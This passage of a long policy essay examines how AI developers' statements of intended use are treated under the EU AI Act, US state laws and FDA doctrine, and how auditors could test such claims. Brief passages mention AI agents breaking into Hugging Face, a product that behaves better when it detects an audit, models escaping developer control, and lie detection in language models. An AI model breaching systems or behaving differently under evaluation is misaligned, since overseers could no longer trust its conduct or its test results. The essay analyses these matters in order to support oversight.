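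Anthropic argued that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to the opening of the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. For weapons, this is a claim about what the product can safely do, like a car maker's statement that its automated driving system should not be used in snow. For surveillance, it is also a moral objection, which would remain even if the model worked perfectly.

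The department replied that it wanted neither. According to the radio station WFMD, its spokesman said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already sets the limits on the armed forces, and a supplier should not add its own. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But it doesn't answer the claim that the model is unreliable, since a lawful use can still be beyond what the product does well.

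Two federal courts have reached different results under different laws. In California, a judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for the company in August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and called the record behind the government's actions "slim". Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found the supply chain risk designation to be "unlawful retaliation".

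On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

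A developer can enforce its limits because it can change the model, update the classifiers and cut off access. The judges in the majority accepted that a customer may treat this power, which underlies every control described above, as a security risk. A company that depends on Claude for its payroll might have a similar worry, though it couldn't put its supplier on a government list.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department around the time of Anthropic's refusal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* names three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also criticises other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI keeps the models on cloud servers rather than installing them on devices in the field, so it can run and update its own classifiers. This is a better safeguard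 than a clause alone, because OpenAI can see at least some of what the customer does.

The contract is looser than the list of prohibited uses suggests. According to the text OpenAI published, it permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it could relax part of this limit without asking OpenAI. OpenAI's classifiers might still detect the new use, but the company would have to decide whether to block something the clause no longer prohibited.

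## What AI law does with a developer's statement of purpose

A usage policy is part of a contract, so enforcement is mainly up to the developer. The European Union's AI Act also gives legal weight to a statement of purpose, because a company's duties depend largely on the purpose it states for its product. American state laws on frontier AI require developers to publish their models' intended uses, but the published statement has little legal effect.

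### How the EU defines purpose and misuse

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines the intended purpose of an AI system as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Its intention is judged by its instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documents.

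Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the stated purpose, deliberate or not, that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A driver who used Autopilot on unsuitable roads without having read Tesla's guidance wasn't misusing it under NHTSA's definition. That driver probably would have been under a definition like the EU's, and the maker would have had to expect it.

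Because it includes "conditions of use", an intended purpose is closer to a driving domain than a list of prohibitions is. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider can't show good performance without stating what the system is for. But the definition of intended purpose doesn't come with a standard vocabulary like ISO 34503, so a provider can describe the context only as "office work", at least until the system counts as high-risk.

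### Why providers prefer a modest purpose

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that the law requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. If one company builds a CV sorter and another builds a recipe app on the same model, only the CV sorter is high-risk.

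The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, keep technical documentation, and tell deployers how accurate the system is and when it may fail. These disclosures give a clinic or an employer much of the information missing from today's usage policies and system cards.

Providers classify their own systems and, for most uses in Annex III, assess their own compliance. National authorities supervise them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amended the Act, notes that only the biometric systems in Annex III currently involve outside assessment bodies. This arrangement resembles American self-certification of cars, except that EU providers have detailed requirements to certify against. The arrangement also gives every provider a reason to describe its product modestly.

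### Writing high-risk uses out of the terms

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would make it much harder for a provider to avoid the duties just by adding a sentence to its terms of service that forbids all high-risk uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, authorities would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms wouldn't help a provider whose examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Any limit would have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

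The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed general-purpose systems have high-risk purposes. It adds that many providers' marketing mentions recruitment, legal research or decisions by public bodies, all of which relate to Annex III.

Anthropic and OpenAI would find it hard to rebut such a presumption, because their policies mostly allow high-risk uses with human review instead of excluding them. Under the draft's approach, a chatbot sold under either policy would seem to have high-risk uses among its purposes. The high-risk rules apply to finished systems such as a chatbot, but not to the underlying model, which has its own chapter in the Act.

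The draft guidelines are a sensible answer to the earlier example of the car maker that declared rain outside the domain while drivers carried on in the rain. They require consistent documents but, unlike California's rules for cars, do not require a design that prevents the excluded use. A provider that removes hiring from its manual, terms and advertisements would apparently satisfy them even if its chatbot still ranked CVs for anyone who asked.

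The guidelines also wouldn't bind anyone. The Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could ask the Court to rule that a plain exclusion is enough.

### When the customer changes the purpose

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. An employer might do this by screening CVs with an office assistant whose developer forbids its use for hiring decisions. CEE Legal Matters discusses a similar example involving Microsoft's Copilot and quotes a lawyer who calls such provisions a potential "massive time bomb", because a company could become a provider without realising it.

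The original company then stops being the provider of that system but normally has to help the new provider. Since the July amendments, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original company does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

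The table applies these rules, and the draft guidelines, to an employer that screens CVs with an office assistant.

| How the assistant is sold | Who has the provider's duties | Help the seller owes the employer under Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| For recruitment | Seller | Not applicable: the seller has the duties itself |
| For almost anything, without consistent limits | Seller, under the draft guidelines | Not applicable |
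| Terms forbid hiring, but advertisements show recruiters using it | Seller, under the draft guidelines | Not applicable |
| For summarising meetings, with no clear ban on high-risk uses | Employer | Documents, known failures, access for testing |
| All materials clearly rule out high-risk uses | Employer | None |

In the last row, the employer has all the duties and the least information. This is defensible, because requiring a seller to help customers break its own terms would be strange. An employer without the documents could hardly comply with the Act, so it would have to stop using the assistant for hiring. But that protects job applicants only if somebody discovers that the employer is using it this way. A manager who pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to report it, and the seller's classifiers may not flag it.

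Much also depends on what "clearly specified" means. The draft guidelines would stop a seller from avoiding high-risk duties with one sentence in its terms, but Article 25 doesn't state whether such a sentence is enough to end the duty to help. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities.

A company that builds a recruitment product on someone else's model is in a simpler position, since it is the provider from the start. Article 25 requires the company and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer would sign such an agreement with everyone who downloads its model from Hugging Face.

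### A ban that doesn't stop at the stated purpose

For one kind of harm, the EU has gone beyond the developer's stated purpose. The July amendments prohibit AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers providers if their system is intended to produce such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and they have no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

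A provider therefore can't defend itself by pointing to its usage policy alone. In the regulation's explanatory recitals, Parliament and the Council list measures that could count as safeguards, including removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, using classifiers, restricting use and detecting abuse. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art, demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely, and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider must also respond to reports that they have failed.

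This is much closer to how regulators treat a driving domain. The provider has to consider how people will actually use the product, and an authority can test whether its safeguards work. It would be harder to extend this approach to high-stakes uses that depend on human review, because a classifier can't detect whether that review takes place.

### What a model's provider must document

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must give companies that build on their models the information listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, including the tasks the model is intended to perform, the types of systems it can go into, and the acceptable use policies that apply. The documentation they keep for regulators must contain the same items, according to Prighter's *Annex XI*.

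In the EU, a usage policy is part of a legally required document. Annex XII requires a developer to supply the policy but doesn't specify what it should contain. The annex also requires the format of inputs and outputs and the origin of the training data, but doesn't mention error rates or known failures. Under another provision of the Act, the documentation should give companies that build on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. A clinic's software supplier could cite that wording to ask for more information, though it might have to argue over what counts as a good understanding.

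When a customer changes the purpose of an office assistant, Article 25 may require the seller to disclose known failures, but a model developer's minimum disclosure list doesn't include them. The developer's list matters more for the clinic's tool in the earlier example, because the supplier lacks the developer's knowledge of how the model fails.

### The AI Office's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the developer's lawyers wrote it.

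The European Commission can also test a model itself. *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. *Article 93* then lets it ask the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also make a developer's promises binding. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

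These powers would have helped the California DMV with Cruise. A regulator that suspects a company has left something out can demand the missing information, test the product and impose a penalty that a large company would notice. But the AI Office can only check a scope claim (a developer's statement of the uses, users or conditions for which its model is meant or considered safe) against a rule, and the rules on scope require little. If a developer's documents state that a model is intended for "coding", the Office can check that the developer filled in the entry, but no rule sets a success rate that the model must meet.

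Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the broader criticism that the Office has to enforce the law using definitions that developers largely set themselves. In some tests of GPT-6 Astra's dangerous capabilities, for example, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and make its model appear less dangerous. Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, so outsiders can compare them.

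The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their duties. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies. Only formal European standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

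The July amendments also divided supervision of finished products. The AI Office alone oversees a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Products under other safety laws and some high-risk uses are exceptions. ChatGPT would generally come under the AI Office, while a tool that another company builds on the same model would come under a national authority. The AI Office and the national authority could judge the same usage policy differently, much as two vehicle authorities could disagree about the same safety case.

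### High-risk duties have to wait

The rules that give intended purpose most of its legal force don't apply yet. Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments moved them to 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on how a provider manages quality. Without standards, a provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant for its CV sorter, and national authorities weren't ready to tell it. The delay is understandable, but for another year a provider loses little by describing its product's purpose carelessly.

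Some systems will get longer, because a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the cut-off date can generally keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years. An AI product whose underlying model changes every few months might lose it quickly, but only if authorities regard a new model as a significant change in design, which providers will have a strong incentive to dispute.

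### What California asks for, and what it punishes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it has the same weakness as SB 1047's threshold, which would probably not have covered o1-mini.

When one of these developers releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. The statute requires the report to include the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use, along with simpler facts such as the languages it supports. The developer can put all this in a system card and doesn't have to show that the model works well for its intended uses. The four strengths that Google DeepMind lists under intended use for Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably meet the requirement to state intended uses.

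Large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

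SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements only on certain subjects. Covered developers may not make them about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers also may not make them about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

The bans therefore don't cover most scope claims. The state could seek a penalty if a large developer falsely stated that its tests showed its model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons. But the bans wouldn't apply if the same developer claimed that its model was suited to reading X-rays when its own tests showed otherwise. Missed cancers could kill far more than 50 people over time, but not in a single incident of the kind the law covers.

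California can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a compliant report, and it could also argue that a report might not comply if it omitted a use the developer was actively promoting. But this argument would apply only to a false account of what the developer intends, and a developer can truthfully describe a model as "intended for coding" even if it codes badly.

SB 53 sets a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and the section that sets it mentions only large developers. Smaller developers must also list their models' intended uses, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. Other laws, including those on misleading advertising, may fill some of these gaps.

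*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's general approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check. The law also produces information that lawmakers can use later. This makes sense for catastrophic risk, where a developer has to describe its assessments and their results. But SB 53 requires no evidence for intended uses, so public bodies have almost nothing to verify.

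### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

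Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that closely mirrors the other two but also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Some duties, including whistleblower protections, start on 1 January 2027. The duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

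An auditor could find out whether a developer does what its framework promises. Neither of the other states requires anyone outside government to check this. But the audit will probably do little for ordinary scope claims. All three laws concentrate on the most severe harms, and only the state's attorney general can enforce each one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A patient who relied on a false statement about a model's medical uses couldn't sue under any of them.

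Congress is considering bills on frontier AI but had passed none by early December 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. It also describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well. A federal law that copied the state model would probably treat a statement of intended uses as one more item to publish.

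### How device law finds the intended use

American medical device law has dealt for decades with makers who understate what their products are for. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so makers have an obvious reason to deny that intent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore looks for what its regulation on intended use calls "objective intent". It can infer this from labels, advertisements and what sales staff tell customers, but also from the product's design and how the maker distributes it.

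If a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises, the FDA may treat that knowledge as evidence of intent. Since 2021, the regulation has said that the agency won't conclude that the maker of a device already lawfully on the market intends a new use just because the maker knows that health professionals use the device that way. A general chatbot that has never been through the device system wouldn't obviously benefit from this limit.

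In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, about a feature that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP considered it a wellness feature, which medical device law generally doesn't regulate. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, whatever the maker calls it. The agency relaxed its guidance on wellness products in January 2026, so it might treat a similar feature differently today.

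This test goes further than the EU's definition, which relies on what the provider writes and says. Under the American rule, OpenAI's 2025 statement that its services were "not intended" for diagnosis or treatment would be only one piece of evidence. The FDA could counter it with the launch of ChatGPT Health and OpenAI's knowledge that people commonly use ChatGPT to understand lab results.

That evidence wouldn't settle the matter, because medical websites also explain lab results, and general information about a high reading isn't a diagnosis. But a chatbot can move from general information to diagnosis within a conversation, when the patient adds an age, two symptoms and a list of drugs. Congress has exempted some software from device law if it advises health professionals and they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A clinic's second-opinion tool could therefore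 be exempt because a clinician checks its answers, but that exemption wouldn't cover a product that gives the same answers directly to patients.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health without FDA clearance as a medical device. The intended-use rule would give the agency grounds to ask whether the product needs clearance, but it doesn't force the agency to act. If the FDA decided that a general chatbot was a device, it would have to review the chatbot for particular medical uses, which somebody would first have to list.

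## How a scope claim could be audited

None of these AI laws requires anyone to test whether a general-purpose model works well in the uses its developer names. An independent auditor could test this for one product at a time. The clinic's second-opinion tool from the earlier example excludes pregnancy, emergencies, cancer drugs and scans. The table lists the steps of an audit of that tool, what the auditor would need for each, and who could provide it.

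| Step | Access the auditor needs | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the claim into testable statements | Policies, contracts, system prompt | Deployer and developer; some documents are public |
| Test inside the domain and just beyond its edge | A test copy of the finished product, with working tools | Deployer, with the developer's consent |
| Test the run-time safeguards | A way to switch each one off; staff willing to take part | Developer for its classifiers; deployer for the rest |
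| Sample real use | Conversation logs, or a way to run searches on them | Whoever stores the logs, within privacy law |
| Check incident records | Complaints, corrections, internal incident reports | Deployer and developer; a regulator for reports it has received |
| Repeat after changes | Notice of each new model, prompt or policy | Deployer and developer |

A regulator with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, could demand some of this access from a developer that refused. If anyone can download the model, the auditor can test it without asking the developer, but there may be no central log of real use to sample.

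### From a clause to a test

A testable statement names a set of uses, an event to count and the highest acceptable rate. "Suitable for second opinions in primary care" does none of this. The auditor might replace it with these statements:

- For adults with one of 40 listed complaints, at most 2% of answers contain advice that two doctors independently judge harmful.
- When the notes mention an excluded subject, the tool declines at least 99% of the time.
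- Clinicians record a decision on every answer before the patient hears it.
- Clinicians catch at least 95% of harmful answers.

The numbers are invented, and choosing real ones means deciding how much harm is acceptable, which no test can settle. The company should commit to its numbers before it sees any results. It should also define vague wording such as OpenAI's "appropriate involvement" in advance, because otherwise it could choose a meaning that its results already satisfy. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a standard or a defined set of expectations.

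Software can do some of the work of translating written limits into checks. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that turns a written privacy policy into automatic checks on what an AI agent does with data. Privacy suits this approach because a program can more easily track which data an agent sends, and where, than determine whether a diagnosis is wrong.

### Both sides of the edge

The auditor tests the tool inside its stated domain by giving it realistic notes and having doctors grade the answers. The cases should match the clinic's mix of patients, since a tool may do well on coughs and badly on chest pain.

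Near the edge of the stated scope, the most informative tests are pairs of cases that differ in one fact. The auditor could submit notes on a 30-year-old woman with back pain, then the same notes with "ten weeks pregnant" added. The tool should answer the first and decline the second. A harder test would replace that phrase with a mention of an appointment with a midwife.

The tool can also decline too often. To test for this kind of error, *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a study of software that checks agents against privacy rules while they work, used two sets of 50 harmless conversations for each agent. One set contained ordinary requests, and the other contained conversations that looked suspicious but broke no rule, for example because customers volunteered their own addresses. The equivalent in the clinic would be a note that the patient's sister is pregnant.

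The auditor could also switch off the refusals and grade the tool's answers about pregnant patients to measure how badly it performs outside its domain. The two sets of grades would give rough estimates of the harm rates in the earlier formula.

Agents that use tools need a more elaborate test. *PROBE* (2026), which trains an automated auditor for such agents, counts each broken policy only once, so that the auditor can't report 200 breaches by triggering the same trivial one 200 times. Many of the most serious policies also apply only after an agent has changed or cancelled something, so a test copy without working tools would miss them.

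*PROBE* also requires realistic dialogue, because a failure that appears only in a conversation no customer would have doesn't show that customers can encounter it. This requirement is right for claims about ordinary use but wrong for claims about deliberate misuse, since attackers write strange messages on purpose.

An auditor who sends such messages may look like an attacker and lose their account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal and contractual protection for good-faith testing if auditors follow established practice.

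### Testing the safeguards, including the people

The auditor should test each safeguard with the others turned off. A test of the whole product might never show which safeguard blocked a request, and three safeguards that all miss the same disguised request protect against it no better than one.

Clinicians are also a safeguard, and the auditor can measure how well they catch errors by planting some. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with X-ray machines that occasionally insert an image of a weapon into a scan. A clinic could mix known mistakes into answers about fictional patients and count how many the clinicians correct. The result would fill the empty "reviewer" field in the medical example. Clinicians who know about the exercise may read more carefully than usual, so the result probably overstates how often they catch mistakes in normal work.

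A dishonest company could also give the auditor a more careful version of the product than its customers get. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly lowered their emissions when their software recognised an emissions test. The auditor can secretly buy ordinary accounts and compare the answers, but some tricks are hard to detect from answers alone.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what different kinds of access are worth. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far these could see into a model, how many queries they could make and how large they were. The best kind of access depended on the task:

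- To estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the classifier's internals.
- To detect whether a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input, access to internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, some access to internal layers was crucial. More of it didn't always help with kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on.

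Most statements in a scope claim are rates, such as the gap between groups, so a large allowance of queries may be more useful to the auditor than access to the model's weights. It is also easier for a developer to grant. But queries may not be enough when the auditor doubts the developer's honesty. The results are a rough guide, since the first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers built themselves.

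### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose the auditor reads n randomly chosen conversations and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% limit used earlier for test miles:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n limit comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 conversations without a breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. On a service with a million conversations a month, that is up to 1,000 breaches a month. One breach in the sample would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630.

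The limit holds only for the population that the auditor sampled. If 2% of the clinic's conversations mention pregnancy, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. Finding no breaches in those 60 is still consistent with a breach rate of 5% in conversations that mention pregnancy. The auditor should therefore sample rare but dangerous cases separately. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, so 3,000 conversations from ten clinicians provide less evidence than 3,000 from a thousand clinicians.

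Car makers face the same arithmetic with much rarer events. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to match the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With confidence C and a chance R of completing a mile without a death, the distance is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, this gives 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than the earlier estimate because RAND used a lower death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

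To estimate the death rate to within 20%, not just show that it is below a limit, the fleet would have to record (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles without one would be informative, but real cars won't have perfect records, so Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety for deaths and injuries.

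A language model can produce test conversations far faster than a car can cover miles, but someone has to grade them. A doctor who spends five minutes on each conversation needs 250 hours to grade 3,000. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, doctors would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a failure, which would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

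### When software does the reading

Automatic detectors could save that time, but, like developers' classifiers, they have trouble with rare breaches. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a breach, and a detector catches 90% of breaches (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of conversations without one (its specificity). The table shows the expected results for 100,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
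|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No breach | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. An auditor who reported the share of flagged conversations as the breach rate would overstate the true rate almost elevenfold.

If f is the share of conversations flagged, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, the auditor can correct for this:

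p = (f − (1 − t)) / (s − (1 − t))

In this example, the correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the auditor believes the specificity is 98.9% instead of 99%, the estimate falls below zero.

It is safer for people to read all 1,089 flagged conversations, which takes about 91 hours, and a random sample of the rest. Finding no breaches in a sample of 3,000 would still not rule out about 99 missed breaches among all the unflagged conversations, although the true number is 10.

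Real detectors may do worse than this example. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* reports that GPT-4o mini, an older, small model, agreed with the study's own check on 88% of 251 violations of European privacy rules and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless conversations. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contained a breach, about 2% of its flags would be correct. Agreement ranged from 71% on consent to 100% on requests to erase data, so an auditor would need to calibrate a detector separately for each rule.

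### Looking at real use without reading it

An auditor needs records of real conversations to learn how often people use a product outside its domain, because tests can't show this. In a clinic, those records contain patients' medical details.

Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, is one way for staff to see what people use Claude for and how often, usually without reading anyone's messages. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. The model then names each group, and the system removes groups too small to protect the people in them.

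An auditor could ask a developer to run such a system and hand over only the counts. To check that it works, the auditor could add a few hundred invented conversations about pregnancy and see whether the counts rise by the right amount. A bigger problem is that the system removes small groups, because a rare and dangerous use may be what the auditor is looking for. Counting the answers to a fixed question, such as whether the patient was pregnant, would avoid this. To protect individuals, the developer could add a little random noise, which would hardly change a count of 500.

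Published studies show that people often use chatbots for sensitive subjects. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used automatic classifiers so that nobody had to read the messages. About 5.7% of messages, or more than 140 million of the roughly 2.5 billion sent each day, concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. Anthropic reported the same year that 2.9% of conversations on its consumer app were about emotional support, personal advice or companionship.

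These figures classify use by subject and don't measure how often users break the rules. The health category includes both skin-care tips and questions about chemotherapy, and the rules may allow both. The ChatGPT study covered only consumer accounts, so it had no data on the clinics, insurers and employers that high-stakes clauses mostly concern.

For those customers, the deployer's own records may be more useful than the developer's. A clinic's software can record how long each answer stayed on the screen before the clinician accepted it. An auditor could then see that a clinician had accepted 40 answers in two minutes, which the conversations alone would not reveal.

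### Incident records

The auditor should compare the company's list of incidents with an independent one, drawn from sources such as patients' complaints. The overlap shows roughly how complete the company's list is. Suppose the company recorded 40 incidents and the auditor found 20, of which 10 are also on the company's list. The company has then recorded about half of all incidents, so the true total is around 80. This estimate of the total is too low if both lists tend to include the same conspicuous cases, as they probably would.

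After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the only outside investigation was narrow. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The incident fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, which covers a narrow class of severe events. A wrong diagnosis from a chatbot is even less likely to appear in any official file, so auditors of ordinary products would depend on company records.

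### When a result expires

The same written policy can have opposite effects on different models. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested two models on 200 cybersecurity incidents, with and without a written policy in the prompt. Adding the policy made GPT-5.2 break the rules less often, by a barely detectable amount, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break them much more often. A deployer that switched from GPT-5.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept its prompt might therefore find that the policy increased violations instead of slightly reducing them.

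Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one fails. The clinic's certificate would name the model version, the system prompt and the kind of clinician, and a new model would suspend it.

Starting again with 3,000 conversations after every update would be expensive, so the auditor could rerun the test cases on each new version and have doctors grade only the answers whose advice has changed. The auditor should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, because the developer may otherwise train the next model on them.

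### The safety case as a format

An auditor ends up with grades, log samples and incident records that mean little separately. A safety case connects them by stating a claim, the argument for it and the evidence for each step of that argument.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products first published in 2020, lists topics that the maker must address or give a reason for leaving out. It requires an independent assessment but sets no required mileage or pass mark. Once the product is in service, the maker must also track indicators that would reveal a wrong assumption.

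For the clinic, the main claim might be that harmful advice reaches patients in at most 1 in 1,000 consultations. The argument is that the tool gives harmful advice in at most 2% of cases and clinicians catch at least 95% of it, which leaves 2% × 5% = 0.1%. The doctors' grades support the 2%, and the planted errors support the 95%. The auditor should examine the 95% most closely, because if clinicians catch only 80%, four times as many harmful answers get through.

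Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the format to catastrophic risk from AI in 2024. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. None of these arguments shows that a model is good at a job, so the driving version is a better guide for most scope claims.

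A safety case can also make weak reasoning look thorough. After a British Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died, an official review found that its safety case was written largely on the assumption that the aircraft was already safe. An auditor therefore has to look for evidence against the claim, as well as check that a document supports every step.

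### Proposals for independent auditors

Carnegie's "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In their November 2026 report on implementing it, Singer and colleagues write that the approach is meant to ease the dilemma between regulating too early, which may entrench bad policy, and too late, which may leave society exposed. They argue that California needs a stronger group of evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. Both would help in auditing scope claims, although their report is mainly about severe risks.

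Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of developers' judgement calls, not test results. For each judgement call, the developer would record what it decided and why. One example is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better measurements alone can't settle whether that was acceptable. For scope claims, the list could include decisions about which uses count as high-risk, such as Anthropic's removal of automatically published content from that class. Outsiders could then challenge those decisions.

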